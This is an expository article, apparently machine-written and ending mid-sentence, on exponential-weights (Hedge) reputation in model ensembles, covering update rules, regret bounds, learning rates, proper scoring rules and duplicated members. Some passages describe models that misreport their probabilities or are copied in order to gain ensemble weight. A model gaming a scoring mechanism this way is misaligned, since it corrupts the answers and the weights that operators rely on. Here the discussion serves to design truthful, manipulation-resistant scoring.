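# Exponential-weights reputation in model ensembles: convergence, learning rate and manipulation

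## The reputation update and the setting it works in

An ensemble is a group of models that answer the same question, together with a program that combines their answers into one joint answer. The program needs a way to set how much each model, or member, counts. One method gives every member a reputation, a non-negative number that sets its share in the joint answer. After each task, the method multiplies each member's reputation by an exponential of the payoff that member just earned, which shifts share toward members with better records. Computer scientists call this method exponential weights, or Hedge, and call the members experts, whether they are people, polling firms or software.

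Hedge has strong guarantees as long as the members report what they believe. The guarantees weaken once a member benefits from a higher weight, because an honest report may not earn it the most weight. A member that has built up a large weight can also do more damage than a newcomer could.

### One round

Tasks arrive one after another, and each makes up a round. Most of the theory takes the simplest kind of task, a yes-or-no question whose outcome is 1 or 0, and lets the members answer with probabilities. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, break a round into steps that come to this:

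1. Each member forms a belief, the probability it actually holds that the answer is yes, and submits a report, which is also a probability and may differ from the belief.
2. The program uses the current weights to turn the reports into a joint answer.
3. The outcome arrives.
4. The program compares each report with the outcome and computes a loss between 0 and 1. The payoff is one minus the loss.
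5. The program updates the weights, and the next round starts from them.

The program never sees the belief. It scores the report, and the score alone moves the weight.

The program can carry out step 2 in more than one way. In *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020), Freeman, Pennock and colleagues mostly have the program pick one member at random, with probability equal to its weight, and adopt that member's report. Some of their results also hold when the program takes the weighted average of all the reports. Text and code can't be meaningfully averaged, so for those answers the program has to pick a member or hold a weighted vote.

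Step 4 requires a payoff for every member. With full feedback, every member reports, so every member gets a payoff. With partial feedback, the program consults one member and obtains only that member's payoff. An operator who pays for each model call and cannot afford to call every model will probably have only partial feedback.

In this setting, the tasks need not resemble one another, and a member with a good record need not keep doing well. Freeman and colleagues let an adversary choose both the outcomes and the members' beliefs. The results in this field are therefore worst-case guarantees.

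### The update

Write $w_{i,t}$ for the weight of member $i$ in round $t$, $u_{i,t}$ for its payoff in that round, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a positive number that sets how strongly one result moves the weights. The exponential update is

$$w_{i,t+1} = \frac{w_{i,t}\,\exp(\eta\,u_{i,t})}{\sum_j w_{j,t}\,\exp(\eta\,u_{j,t})}$$

The numerator multiplies the old weight by a factor that grows with the payoff. The denominator adds up the same quantity over all members, so that the new weights sum to one. Adding 0.1 to every member's payoff multiplies all the factors by the same amount and leaves the new weights unchanged, so only differences in payoff matter. For the same reason, writing the factor as $\exp(\eta \times \text{payoff})$ gives the same weights as writing it as $\exp(-\eta \times \text{loss})$, the form used in much of the literature.

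Under Hedge, repeated updates give each member a reputation weight proportional to its starting weight times $\exp(\eta \times \text{total payoff so far})$. With a fixed learning rate, the order of the results does not affect the final weights, so a disastrous answer in round 3 lowers a member's final weight as much as an equally bad one in round 300. The exponential factor is always positive, so a weight can become tiny but never reaches zero.

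A linear version of the rule multiplies each weight by $1 - \eta \times \text{loss}$ and then normalises. In *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, Arora, Hazan and Kale write it with a payoff instead, as a factor of one plus a small constant times the payoff. For small $\eta$ the two rules nearly coincide, because $e^{-x}$ is close to $1 - x$ when $x$ is small. At larger rates the linear rule reduces weights more. With $\eta = 0.5$, a loss of 1 leaves a member with 0.50 of its unnormalised weight under the linear rule and 0.61 under the exponential one.

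The linear rule also slightly favours members with steadier losses. If one member loses 0.5 in each of two rounds and another loses 1 in the first and nothing in the second, Hedge multiplies both weights by the same factor because their total losses are equal. The linear rule at $\eta = 0.5$ multiplies the steady member's weight by $0.75^2 \approx 0.56$ and the erratic member's by 0.50.

### Three models and one question

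Suppose an ensemble has three models, A, B and C, whose payoffs average 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 over many tasks. In any single round, the payoffs vary around those averages. The operator does not know the averages at the start, so gives each model a weight of one third.

In the first round, A reports a probability of 0.8 that the answer is yes, B reports 0.6 and C reports 0.3. With equal weights, the joint answer is their average, 0.567. The correct answer is yes. The program scores each report $p$ against the outcome $r$ by the quadratic loss $(p - r)^2$ and updates the weights with $\eta = 0.5$.

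| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Loss | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Payoff | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Factor, exp(0.5 × payoff) | 1.616 | 1.522 | 1.290 |
| New weight, exponential rule | 0.365 | 0.344 | 0.291 |
| New weight, linear rule | 0.369 | 0.347 | 0.284 |

The three factors sum to 4.428, and dividing each by that sum gives the new exponential weights. If the members repeated their reports in round two, the joint answer would rise from 0.567 to 0.586.

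The averaged answer had a loss of 0.188, whereas picking one member at random would have given an expected loss of 0.23, the mean of the three members' losses. Because the quadratic loss is convex, the loss of the averaged answer is never greater than the average of the members' losses.

One round changes the weights only slightly, but the changes compound over successive rounds. If each model earned exactly its long-run average in a round, the weights would go from one third each to 0.356, 0.338 and 0.306, making A's weight about 5 per cent larger than B's.

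### Where the method came from

The multiplicative idea goes back at least to Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, a technical report whose earlier versions date from 1989. They studied a master algorithm that combines the predictions of a pool of algorithms, one of which might be good, when it isn't known which. Every algorithm in the pool starts with weight 1 and predicts 0 or 1, and the master predicts whichever value has more total weight. When the master is wrong, it multiplies the weight of each algorithm that was wrong by a fixed number $\beta$, where $0 \le \beta < 1$.

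Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the older halving algorithm, which removes a member at its first error. Each mistake by the majority removes at least half of the remaining pool, so if one member never errs, a pool of eight makes at most three mistakes. If no member is perfect, the algorithm eventually removes them all. A positive $\beta$ avoids this, because a member that errs loses influence but can recover its share when others err later. Littlestone and Warmuth also described the randomised version, which picks a member with probability proportional to its weight.

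Freund and Schapire (1997) introduced Hedge in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*. They motivate it with a gambler who keeps losing at the races and decides to let his friends bet for him, dividing his money among them according to how well each is doing. He wants to win nearly as much over the season as if he had given everything to the luckiest friend. Hedge extends weighted majority, which treats predictions only as right or wrong, by allowing any loss between 0 and 1. It multiplies each weight by $\beta$ raised to the power of the loss, which is the exponential rule above with $\beta = e^{-\eta}$. Freund and Schapire noted that their analysis needs only minor changes for any factor between $\beta^{\text{loss}}$ and $1 - (1-\beta) \times \text{loss}$. The upper end is the linear rule with learning rate $1 - \beta$, so the two rules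 share most of their theory.

This work treats the members only as sources of advice, but statisticians had already asked what happens if members have interests of their own. In *Optimal Reporting of Predictions*, Bayarri and Degroot (1989) considered a decision maker who gives each of several forecasters a prior weight and updates it when the result is known. Each forecaster tries to end up with as much weight as possible. They found that honest reporting is always optimal only if forecasters value weight in certain ways, and *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions* (2017) summarizes this condition as a logarithmic utility.

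A decision maker who updates by Bayes' rule multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual result. (This is the exponential rule with the logarithm of that probability as the payoff and $\eta = 1$.) If a forecaster values the logarithm of its odds, meaning its weight divided by the combined weight of all the others, its own report matters only through the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. It maximises the expected value of that term by reporting its belief. If it values its plain share of the total weight instead, honest reporting is not guaranteed to be best, because its report also enters the sum by which the decision maker divides.

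Roughgarden and Schrijvers point out that the 1989 paper offers no guarantee about how well the decision maker does over time. They provided one in 2017 by studying self-interested members in Littlestone and Warmuth's setting.

### Regret, and why a member might misreport

The usual measure of success for the ensemble is regret: its total loss over $T$ rounds minus the total loss of the best single member in hindsight,

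$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t \;-\; \min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_{i,t}$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss of the joint answer and $\ell_{i,t}$ that of member $i$. When the program picks members at random, one takes the expected value. If model A loses 200 points over 1,000 tasks and the ensemble loses 230, the regret is 30, or 0.03 per task. Researchers say that a method has no regret when the regret per task shrinks towards zero as the tasks go on, and Hedge with a suitable learning rate has this property. The standard is a relative one. An ensemble of three bad models can have no regret and still be bad.

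The losses $\ell_{i,t}$ in the formula come from reports. If members shade their reports, the ensemble may do about as well as the best report but much worse than the best belief. An analysis therefore also needs belief regret, which compares the ensemble's loss with the losses that the members' beliefs would have incurred. Freeman and colleagues call this strategic regret and note that it can be higher or lower than regret measured on reported losses. Roughgarden and Schrijvers always define the best expert by belief, and regard guarantees about reported losses as not meaningful by themselves. That seems right for anyone who runs an ensemble to get good answers, because the operator wants to benefit from what the members know.

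Human forecasters have a familiar motive for shading their forecasts. The statistics site FiveThirtyEight publicly rated pollsters, and a pollster with a low rating can lose business. The Good Judgment Project, a team in a geopolitical forecasting contest, gave its top 2 per cent of forecasters the title "superforecaster" and perks such as paid conference travel.

Models can come under this pressure in several ways. An operator may pay each model's supplier according to how much the ensemble uses the model, which gives the supplier a reason to tune it for weight. An operator may also keep only the models with the highest weights, or a developer may use the weight, or something close to it, as the reward in training. Selection and training can have this effect even if a model doesn't want anything. If exaggerated reports earn more weight, selection favors models that exaggerate, and training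 on weight pushes a model toward exaggeration. Saying that a member "cares about" its weight is shorthand for all of these pressures.

### Scoring rules and truthful updates

The first defence against manipulation is the choice of payoff. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster maximises its expected score under its own belief by reporting that belief, and as strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

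The quadratic score is the standard example. A member that believes $b$ and reports $p$ expects a quadratic loss of

$$b(1-p)^2 + (1-b)p^2 = b(1-b) + (p-b)^2$$

The first term on the right is the expected loss due to uncertainty, which no report can avoid. The second is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only at $p = b$. A member that believes 0.7 expects a loss of 0.21 if it reports 0.7 and 0.25 if it reports 0.9. The absolute loss $|p - r|$ is not proper, because a member with the same belief expects a loss of 0.42 if it reports 0.7 but only 0.30 if it reports 1.

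Forecasting platforms use proper scoring rules. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Good Judgment Open uses the Brier (quadratic) score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score has no lower limit, because a member that gives probability zero to an event that then happens scores minus infinity. It therefore does not fit a scheme in which payoffs lie between 0 and 1 unless the operator caps the reports.

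Under a proper scoring rule, a member maximizes its expected score by reporting its belief, but a member's objective in a weighted ensemble is its weight, not its score. An update rule is incentive-compatible, or truthful, if no member can increase its expected weight by reporting anything other than its belief. Freeman and colleagues' definition requires this in every round, for every belief, whatever the other members report and whatever happened in earlier rounds. It covers myopic members, whose only objective is their weight in the next round. The problem is harder for forward-looking members, whose objective also includes their weight in later rounds.

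Whether an update rule is truthful also depends on which weight members try to maximise. Roughgarden and Schrijvers use the raw weight, before normalisation. The linear rule with quadratic loss is then truthful, because expected raw weight falls linearly as expected loss rises, and honest reporting minimises expected loss. Freeman and colleagues object that reputation is relative. Doubling every member's raw weight changes nobody's influence, so a member should maximise its normalised share instead. Under that objective, even the linear rule with quadratic loss is not truthful, because the share's denominator depends on the outcome and on the member's own report.

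## What the weights converge to, and how fast

The update multiplies weights, so its long-run behaviour is easiest to follow in logarithms. Divide the update for member $i$ by the update for member $j$. The two have the same denominator, which cancels, and the logarithm of what remains is

$$\ln\frac{w_{i,t+1}}{w_{j,t+1}} = \ln\frac{w_{i,t}}{w_{j,t}} + \eta\,(u_{i,t} - u_{j,t})$$

Each round adds $\eta$ times the difference in payoff to the log ratio of the two weights, often called the log-odds. Write $U_{i,t}$ for the total payoff of member $i$ over the first $t$ rounds. Adding up the rounds gives

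$$\ln\frac{w_{i,t+1}}{w_{j,t+1}} = \ln\frac{w_{i,1}}{w_{j,1}} + \eta\,(U_{i,t} - U_{j,t})$$

If the members start with equal weights, the starting term is zero, and the ranking by weight is the same as the ranking by total payoff. A constant learning rate sets how much weight a given lead gives a member, but does not affect the ranking. With two members and a lead of 4 points, the leader holds 88 per cent of the weight at $\eta = 0.5$ and 60 per cent at $\eta = 0.1$.

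A larger starting weight gives a member a head start in payoff. Doubling the weight adds $\ln 2$ to the member's log-odds against every other member, which is equivalent to 1.39 points of payoff at $\eta = 0.5$. Because the head start is fixed, any steady difference in payoff eventually outweighs it.

### Steady payoffs and noisy ones

In the running example, models A, B and C average payoffs of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, and $\eta = 0.5$. Suppose first that each model earns exactly its average in every round. After $n$ rounds A leads B by $0.1n$ points and C by $0.3n$, so A's weight is

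$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.05n} + e^{-0.15n}}$$

| Rounds | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 |
| 20 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| 59 | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.993 | 0.007 | under 0.0001 |

A passes 95 per cent of the weight after 59 rounds. This time depends almost entirely on the gap between A's and B's average payoffs, because C has little weight left by then. For two members whose average payoffs differ by $\Delta$, the leader reaches 95 per cent after $\ln 19/(\eta\Delta)$ rounds, or about $2.94/(\eta\Delta)$. If B averaged 0.79 instead of 0.70, A would need nearly 590 rounds.

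Variation in real payoffs matters most early on. Suppose the difference between A's payoff and B's has a standard deviation of 0.3 in each round, independently of other rounds. After 10 rounds, A's expected lead is 1 point with a standard deviation of 0.95, so B has roughly a 15 per cent chance of being ahead. After 59 rounds, that chance is about half a per cent. The expected lead grows in proportion to $n$, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so A's weight tends to 1 as long as the average payoffs don't change.

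The guaranteed rate of convergence is much slower if it must hold for any payoff distribution. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (Mourtada and Gaïffas, 2019) considers losses between 0 and 1 that are independent from round to round. Its proof uses the fact that the better member's lead after $n$ rounds falls below half its expected size with probability at most $e^{-n\Delta^2/8}$. For A and B, with $\Delta = 0.1$, this bound drops below 5 per cent only after about 2,400 rounds. Most ensembles will probably do much better, because the bound has to cover the noisiest possible payoffs.

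If two members are equally good, their log-odds follow a random walk with no drift. With the same standard deviation of 0.3 and $\eta = 0.5$, the log-odds after 1,000 rounds have a standard deviation of 4.7, and log-odds of that size give one member 99 per cent of the pair's combined weight. An operator who finds a member at 99 per cent therefore cannot conclude that it is better than the runner-up without knowing how noisy the payoffs are.

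In very long runs, a weight can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and multiplication can never restore it. Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2025), in *Bayesian Ensembling*, warn that Bayesian model averaging can collapse onto the wrong model in this way and never recover. In the running example, C's unnormalised weight relative to A's falls below the smallest positive number in double precision after about 5,000 rounds. A simple remedy, based on the log-odds form, is to store total payoffs and compute the weights from them when needed.

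### The regret bound

So far the argument has relied on members with stable averages. The best-known result about Hedge drops that assumption. If $K$ members start with equal weights and every loss lies between 0 and 1, then after $T$ rounds, whatever the sequence of losses,

$$R \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

Chernov (2010), in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, proves a version in which the learning rate may fall over time. With a constant rate the argument is shorter. Let $L_{i,t}$ be member $i$'s total loss after $t$ rounds, $L^*$ the smallest total loss after $T$ rounds, and $m_t = \sum_i w_{i,t}\ell_{i,t}$ the weighted average of the members' losses in round $t$. The proof tracks a single number, the sum of the unnormalised weights:

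$$S_t = \sum_i e^{-\eta L_{i,t}}$$

1. At the start every total loss is zero, so $S_0 = K$.

2. At the end, $S_T$ is at least as large as the best member's own term, $e^{-\eta L^*}$. Hence $\ln(S_T/S_0) \ge -\eta L^* - \ln K$.

3. In each round, member $i$'s share of $S_{t-1}$ is exactly its weight $w_{i,t}$, so
$$\frac{S_t}{S_{t-1}} = \sum_i w_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta \ell_{i,t}}$$

4. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality in probability, bounds the logarithm of such an average of exponentials. It gives $\ln(S_t/S_{t-1}) \le -\eta m_t + \eta^2/8$.

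5. Adding this up over $T$ rounds gives $\ln(S_T/S_0) \le -\eta\sum_t m_t + \eta^2 T/8$.

6. The lower bound from step 2 cannot exceed the upper bound from step 5. Rearranging and dividing by $\eta$ gives
$$\sum_t m_t - L^* \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

If the program picks one member at random with probability proportional to weight, its expected loss is $m_t$, so the bound applies directly. If it takes the weighted average of the reports and the loss is convex, its loss is at most $m_t$, so the bound still holds.

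Step 4 is the main step, and *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026) proves its lemma in full. Let $X$ be the loss of a member drawn at random by weight, and let $\psi(\eta)$ be the logarithm of the average of $e^{-\eta(X - m_t)}$. At $\eta = 0$, both $\psi$ and its slope are zero. The second derivative of $\psi$ is the variance of $X$ after the Hedge update, which multiplies each member's probability by $e^{-\eta X}$ and normalises. Because $X$ lies in an interval of length 1, this variance is at most 1/4, the value reached when $X$ is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Integrating this bound twice from 0 gives $\psi(\eta) \le \eta^2/8$.

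So the $\eta T/8$ term is calculated as if the members' losses differed as much as possible in every round. In the first round of the running example, the variance of the three losses was only 0.036, about a seventh of the maximum.

### What the bound guarantees

With three members, 1,000 rounds and $\eta = 0.5$, the ensemble's total loss can exceed the best member's by at most $2.2 + 62.5 = 64.7$, or 0.065 per round, even if an adversary chooses every loss.

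With steady payoffs, the actual regret is much lower. If A, B and C earn their averages in every round and the program picks members at random, the total regret over 1,000 rounds is about 2.3. Nearly all of it corresponds to the $\ln K/\eta$ term, which is roughly the regret from finding out which member is best. The gaps between members hardly change this total over a long run, because a close rival keeps its weight for longer but adds less regret in each round.

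An adversary can push the ensemble's regret close to the full bound. Suppose one of two members loses 1 in odd rounds and nothing in even rounds, and the other does the reverse. The members start with equal weight, so the ensemble's expected loss in the first round is 0.5. The update then gives 62 per cent of the weight to the member that is about to fail, which raises the expected loss to 0.62 in the second round. After two rounds the members' total losses are level again and the cycle repeats. Over 1,000 rounds, each member loses 500 points and the ensemble's expected loss is 561, giving a regret of 61 against a bound of 63.9.

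The weights in this example swing between 50:50 and 38:62 for as long as the pattern continues. The regret bound holds throughout because it limits losses and doesn't require the weights to converge. It doesn't guarantee quality either, since both members here are wrong half the time. At a fixed learning rate $\eta$, the bound per round levels off at $\eta/8$ instead of falling to zero, so the choice of $\eta$ has to depend on the length of the run.

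Averaging the reports can remove the $\eta T/8$ term. Freeman and colleagues note that for losses such as the quadratic one, Hedge with averaged reports and a suitable rate has a regret of order $\ln K$, however long the run. For the quadratic loss and any $\eta$ up to 0.5, the function $e^{-\eta(p-r)^2}$ is concave in the report $p$, so its value at the averaged report is at least $S_t/S_{t-1}$. Using this bound in place of step 4 of the proof above removes the $\eta^2/8$ term, so the regret is at most $\ln K/\eta$, or 2.2 points for the three models at $\eta = 0.5$. In the alternating example, if each member always reports 1 or 0, the averaged answer loses about 0.64 over two rounds, while each member loses 1.

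All of these bounds compare the ensemble with one fixed member over the whole run. If model A is best for 500 rounds and model B for the next 500, the bounds use whichever has the better total over all 1,000 rounds, not a switch from A to B after round 500. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (2012) also considers regret against sequences of members with a few changes, which is a harder standard. Météo-France, the French weather service, handles change more simply in its temperature forecasts. For several years it has run a related weighting method on a sliding window of 60 days, according to *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part I* (Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues, 2025).

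### The best member against the best mixture

Under steady payoffs, Hedge moves all the weight to the best single member. It does so even when a mixture would give better answers.

Suppose the answers to a series of questions are yes half the time, in no predictable order. Model D always reports 0.7 and model E always reports 0.2. Under quadratic loss, a constant report $p$ has an expected loss of $0.25 + (p - 0.5)^2$, which is 0.29 for D and 0.34 for E. Their errors have opposite signs, so mixing the reports can cancel them. A mixture with 60 per cent of the weight on D reports exactly 0.5 and has an expected loss of 0.25.

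Hedge reaches this mixture but does not stay there. With $\eta = 0.5$, D's log-odds against E grow on average by $0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.025$ per round. If payoffs equal their means in every round, the ensemble starts with a joint report of 0.45 and a loss of 0.2525, reaches the best mixture after about 16 rounds, and then keeps shifting weight towards D. After 118 rounds D has 95 per cent of the weight and the joint report's loss is 0.281, which is higher than before any learning.

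The usual regret figure does not show this problem. Over 1,000 rounds, the ensemble loses about 36 points more than the fixed 60:40 mixture. But it loses about 3.6 points less than D, so its regret is negative, which looks like a success.

This happens because Hedge minimises the weighted average of the members' losses, $\sum_i w_i \ell_i$, which is linear in the weights. Its minimum therefore puts all the weight on one member, unless members tie. The operator instead wants to minimise the loss of the weighted average answer, which is a curved function of the weights and can have its minimum at a mixture of members.

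### Exponentiated gradient

An update that lowers the joint loss directly has existed since the 1990s. Kivinen and Warmuth (1997), in *Exponentiated Gradient versus Gradient Descent for Linear Predictors*, observed that choosing among single experts means comparing the program only with weight vectors that put everything on one member. They wanted it to compete with weighted combinations as well. Their exponentiated gradient rule keeps the multiplicative form of Hedge but scores each member by its effect on the joint loss. For the quadratic loss, with joint answer $\bar p_t$, outcome $r_t$ and reports $p_{i,t}$, the factor for member $i$ is

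$$\exp\bigl(-2\eta\,(\bar p_t - r_t)\,p_{i,t}\bigr)$$

Members with higher reports lose weight relative to the others if the joint answer was too high, and gain weight if it was too low. The further off the joint answer was, the larger the shift.

Kivinen and Warmuth derive the rule by balancing closeness to the old weights, which preserves what was learned in earlier rounds, against better performance on the latest example. They measure closeness by relative entropy, $\sum_i w_i \ln(w_i/s_i)$ for new weights $w$ and old weights $s$, and choose weights that approximately minimise this distance plus $\eta$ times the joint loss. Replacing the joint loss with the weighted average of the members' losses gives Hedge.

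With two members and the quadratic loss, the exponentiated gradient rule changes the log-odds of D against E by exactly $-2\eta(\bar p - r)(p_D - p_E)$. Hedge uses the same expression, but replaces the joint answer $\bar p$ with the midpoint of the two reports, here 0.45. The two rules make the same step in the first round, when the weights are equal. After that Hedge continues to use 0.45, so on average it keeps moving weight to D. Under exponentiated gradient, the average shift towards D shrinks as the joint answer approaches 0.5, and reverses if D has more than 60 per cent of the weight. At $\eta = 0.5$, a single outcome moves D's weight from the best mixture's 0.60 to either 0.54 or 0.66, so the weights fluctuate around that mixture unless the rate is small.

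If the update uses $2(\bar p_t - r_t)\,p_{i,t}$ as member $i$'s loss, the regret against the best fixed mixture is at most $\ln K/\eta + \eta T/2$. *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses* (2014) calls this substitution the gradient trick. The substitute loss is linear in the report, so no mixture beats the best single member on it. Because the quadratic loss is convex, the regret against any fixed mixture on the real loss is at most the regret on the substitute. The substitute losses in one round can span an interval of length 2 instead of 1, which makes the variance term four times as large.

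Waxman and colleagues tested how much the choice of target matters by comparing Bayesian model averaging, the Bayes' rule version of Hedge, with several methods that aim for the best mixture, including exponentiated gradient. In one experiment, an outcome depended on 15 inputs and each of 15 models saw only one of them. Model averaging collapsed onto a single model, and the mixture methods predicted far better over 5,000 data points. In a second version, one of the models was the true one, and the mixture methods did nearly as well as model averaging.

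The results on real data are less one-sided. With 100 models of stock-market volatility, exponentiated gradient had a median score of 3.46, against 3.44 for model averaging. On one robotics dataset whose inputs drifted over time, it scored 0.56, against 0.61 for model averaging, even after the researchers smoothed the update to stop severe instabilities. Another mixture method, the online Newton step, scored 0.70 on the same data. So mixing seems to help when no single model is right, though exponentiated gradient is not always the best way to find the mixture.

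An operator who doesn't know which case applies can run both kinds of ensemble and combine them in a second ensemble. Waxman and colleagues show that, with logarithmic scores and Bayesian averaging in the second ensemble, its total score trails that of the best single model by at most $\ln K + \ln 2$. For three models ($K = 3$), that is 1.8 points, however long the run.

Exponentiated gradient has drawbacks in a reputation system. It works only where the program can average the answers, which excludes free text. Its weights also no longer measure how good each member is. In the example above, E keeps about 40 per cent of the weight despite having the worse record, because its errors offset D's. Each member's score depends on the joint answer, and so on every member's current weight. The substitute loss is also not a proper scoring rule, which is a serious drawback for an operator worried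 about honest reporting. A member with little weight whose belief is above the joint answer gets its best expected score by reporting 1, whatever its exact belief.

### Near-identical members

Many language models share training data or a base model, so an ensemble may contain members that give nearly the same answers. These members receive nearly equal payoffs in each round, so the log-odds between them stay close to the starting value and their weights rise and fall together.

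A block of $m$ identical members counts $m$ times. Its combined log-odds against an outsider are $\ln m$ higher than a single copy's, which gives it a head start of $\ln m/\eta$ points. Deliberate copying exploits this head start. If the running example contained two copies of B, A would take 73 rounds instead of 59 to pass 95 per cent. The head start grows only with the logarithm of $m$, so even large blocks do limited harm in the long run. Against 98 copies of B, A would start with 1 per cent of the weight and still pass 95 per cent after 151 rounds, though in the meantime the joint answer would be little more than B's.

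The ensemble learns faster if the best member is the one with copies. In step 2 of the proof, $S_T$ then contains $m$ terms as large as the best member's, so $\ln K$ becomes $\ln(K/m)$. With 100 members, 50 of them copies of the best, the points lost in finding a good member at $\eta = 0.5$ fall from 9.2 to 1.4. *Online-to-PAC Conversions* (2023) proves a more general bound, which replaces $\ln K$ with the relative entropy between the starting weights and any group of members chosen for comparison. *Prediction with Advice of Unknown Number of Experts* (2010) similarly distinguishes between the nominal and effective numbers of experts, and notes that some algorithms with good guarantees against the best expert perform rather badly when the nominal number is much larger than the effective one.

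Copies also make the weights harder to interpret. Two copies of A would each level off at about half the total weight, so neither would look dominant. A rule that keeps only members above 60 per cent would discard both, although together they hold nearly all the weight.

Members that are almost as good as the best one, but not copies of it, lose their weight slowly. Mourtada and Gaïffas point out that such members often make the same errors as the best one, so the difference between their payoffs contains little noise. In that case, a larger learning rate could safely reduce their weights sooner.

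## How the learning rate shapes learning

The regret bound from the last section, $\ln K/\eta + \eta T/8$, has one term that shrinks as the learning rate rises and one that grows. The first is the one-off cost of finding a good member. The second is a charge for every round in which the weights can overreact. Their product doesn't depend on $\eta$, so their sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

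$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{8\ln K}{T}}, \qquad R \le \sqrt{\frac{T\ln K}{2}}$$

De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013) point out in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* that this matches a known lower bound on worst-case regret, so no other rule can guarantee much lower regret.

For three models and 1,000 tasks, the best rate is about 0.094, which gives a bound of 23.4 points. Doubling or halving this rate raises the bound only to 29.3, so a rough guess will do, but a rate ten times too large or too small raises it to about 118. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) likewise concludes from a similar bound that a long run calls for a slower rate and a large number of options for a faster one. The number of models matters much less than the number of tasks, because only its logarithm enters the formula.

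The tuned rate limits regret in the worst case but raises it in easier ones. In the last section's alternating example, where two members take turns failing, lowering $\eta$ from 0.5 to 0.094 cuts the regret over 1,000 rounds from 61 points to about 12. When A, B and C earn their averages in every round, the same change raises the regret from 2.3 points to 11.8.

### Speed against error

A high rate moves weight to the best member sooner, but on less evidence. Suppose that each task is simply right or wrong, and that A, B and C are right independently with probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. In one round, the difference between A's payoff and B's has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.61. The table shows how long A would take to reach 95 per cent of the weight if payoffs equalled their means, and how likely it is that B has the higher total payoff at that point. (The probabilities use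 a normal approximation and split ties evenly.)

| Learning rate | Rounds until A reaches 95% | Chance that B leads by then | Leader's share of the pair's weight at a 2-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 26% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 59 | 10% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 295 | 0.2% | 55% |

At $\eta = 2$, an operator who checks the weights after 15 tasks has about a one in four chance of finding the wrong model ahead of A, often by a wide margin.

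If the members' averages are stable, this error corrects itself. As $\eta$ goes to infinity, Hedge becomes follow-the-leader, which puts all the weight on the member with the best total so far. De Rooij and colleagues show that follow-the-leader's regret is at most the number of times the leader changes. For the three right-or-wrong models, its expected loss relative to A is at most about 2.6 points under the normal approximation, however long the run. Hedge with $\eta = 0.094$ loses 11.8 points even without noise. So follow-the-leader does best when members are stable. The reason to use a low rate is that the record may keep misleading the program, as it does when members alternate.

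An operator who drops low-weight members should be more careful, because dropping a member makes a temporary error permanent. A low learning rate also limits how much a member can gain by misreporting over many rounds.

### The scale of the payoffs

The update depends only on the product of $\eta$ and the payoff difference, so multiplying every payoff by 100 has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 100. This is easy to do by accident. In the first round of the running example, A earned 0.96 and B earned 0.84. If the program recorded them as 96 and 84 and kept $\eta = 0.5$, A's weight would become about 400 times B's after one task.

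The remedy is to divide the rate by the range of the losses. If losses lie between 0 and $M$, Pfitzner and colleagues give the best rate as $\sqrt{8\ln K/T}/M$. The proof uses the spread of the members' losses within a round, which can be much smaller than the range the scoring rule allows. If every report lies between 0.4 and 0.6, quadratic losses in any one round differ by at most 0.2. The best rate for 1,000 tasks then rises from 0.094 to 0.47, and the bound falls from 23.4 points to 4.7. But the operator has to know in advance that the reports will stay in that band.

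Some losses, such as the logarithmic loss, have no maximum. *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* (2025) studies Hedge-type methods for such losses, assuming only that their expected square is at most some unknown number $\theta$. It finds that earlier methods which adapt to the range of the losses guarantee a regret of order $\sqrt{\theta T\ln K} + \sqrt{KT}$. The second term grows faster with the number of members $K$, as $\sqrt{K}$ rather than $\sqrt{\ln K}$, so it can be the larger of the two in a large ensemble.

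### Bayes' rule and other cases with a constant rate

Bayes' rule is the exponential rule with the logarithmic score as the payoff and $\eta = 1$. If one of the members gives the correct probabilities, each member's weight is the posterior probability that it is the correct one. In the first round of the running example, the three models assigned probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 to the correct answer, so their weights after that round are 0.47, 0.35 and 0.18. The quadratic score at $\eta = 0.5$ moved the weights only to 0.37, 0.34 and 0.29.

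The rate needs no tuning here because overreacting adds nothing to the regret. The joint report is the weighted average of the members' probabilities, and its logarithmic loss in each round is exactly $-\ln(S_t/S_{t-1})$, where $S_t$ is the sum of unnormalised weights from the earlier proof. When these losses are summed, the only regret left comes from having to find the best member. Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) give a bound of $\ln K$ on this regret, whatever the number of rounds. For three models, that is about 1.1 points of logarithmic loss.

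A single report of probability zero for something that then happens removes a member for good. The Bayesian interpretation of the weights assumes that one member is right. De Rooij and colleagues mention that a Bayesian might put a prior on the learning rate, but they warn that this can fail dramatically when every model under consideration is wrong, which is probably the usual situation.

Other curved losses share the property. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) states the general condition, which goes by the name of mixability: for any weights and any reports, there must be some joint answer whose loss is at most

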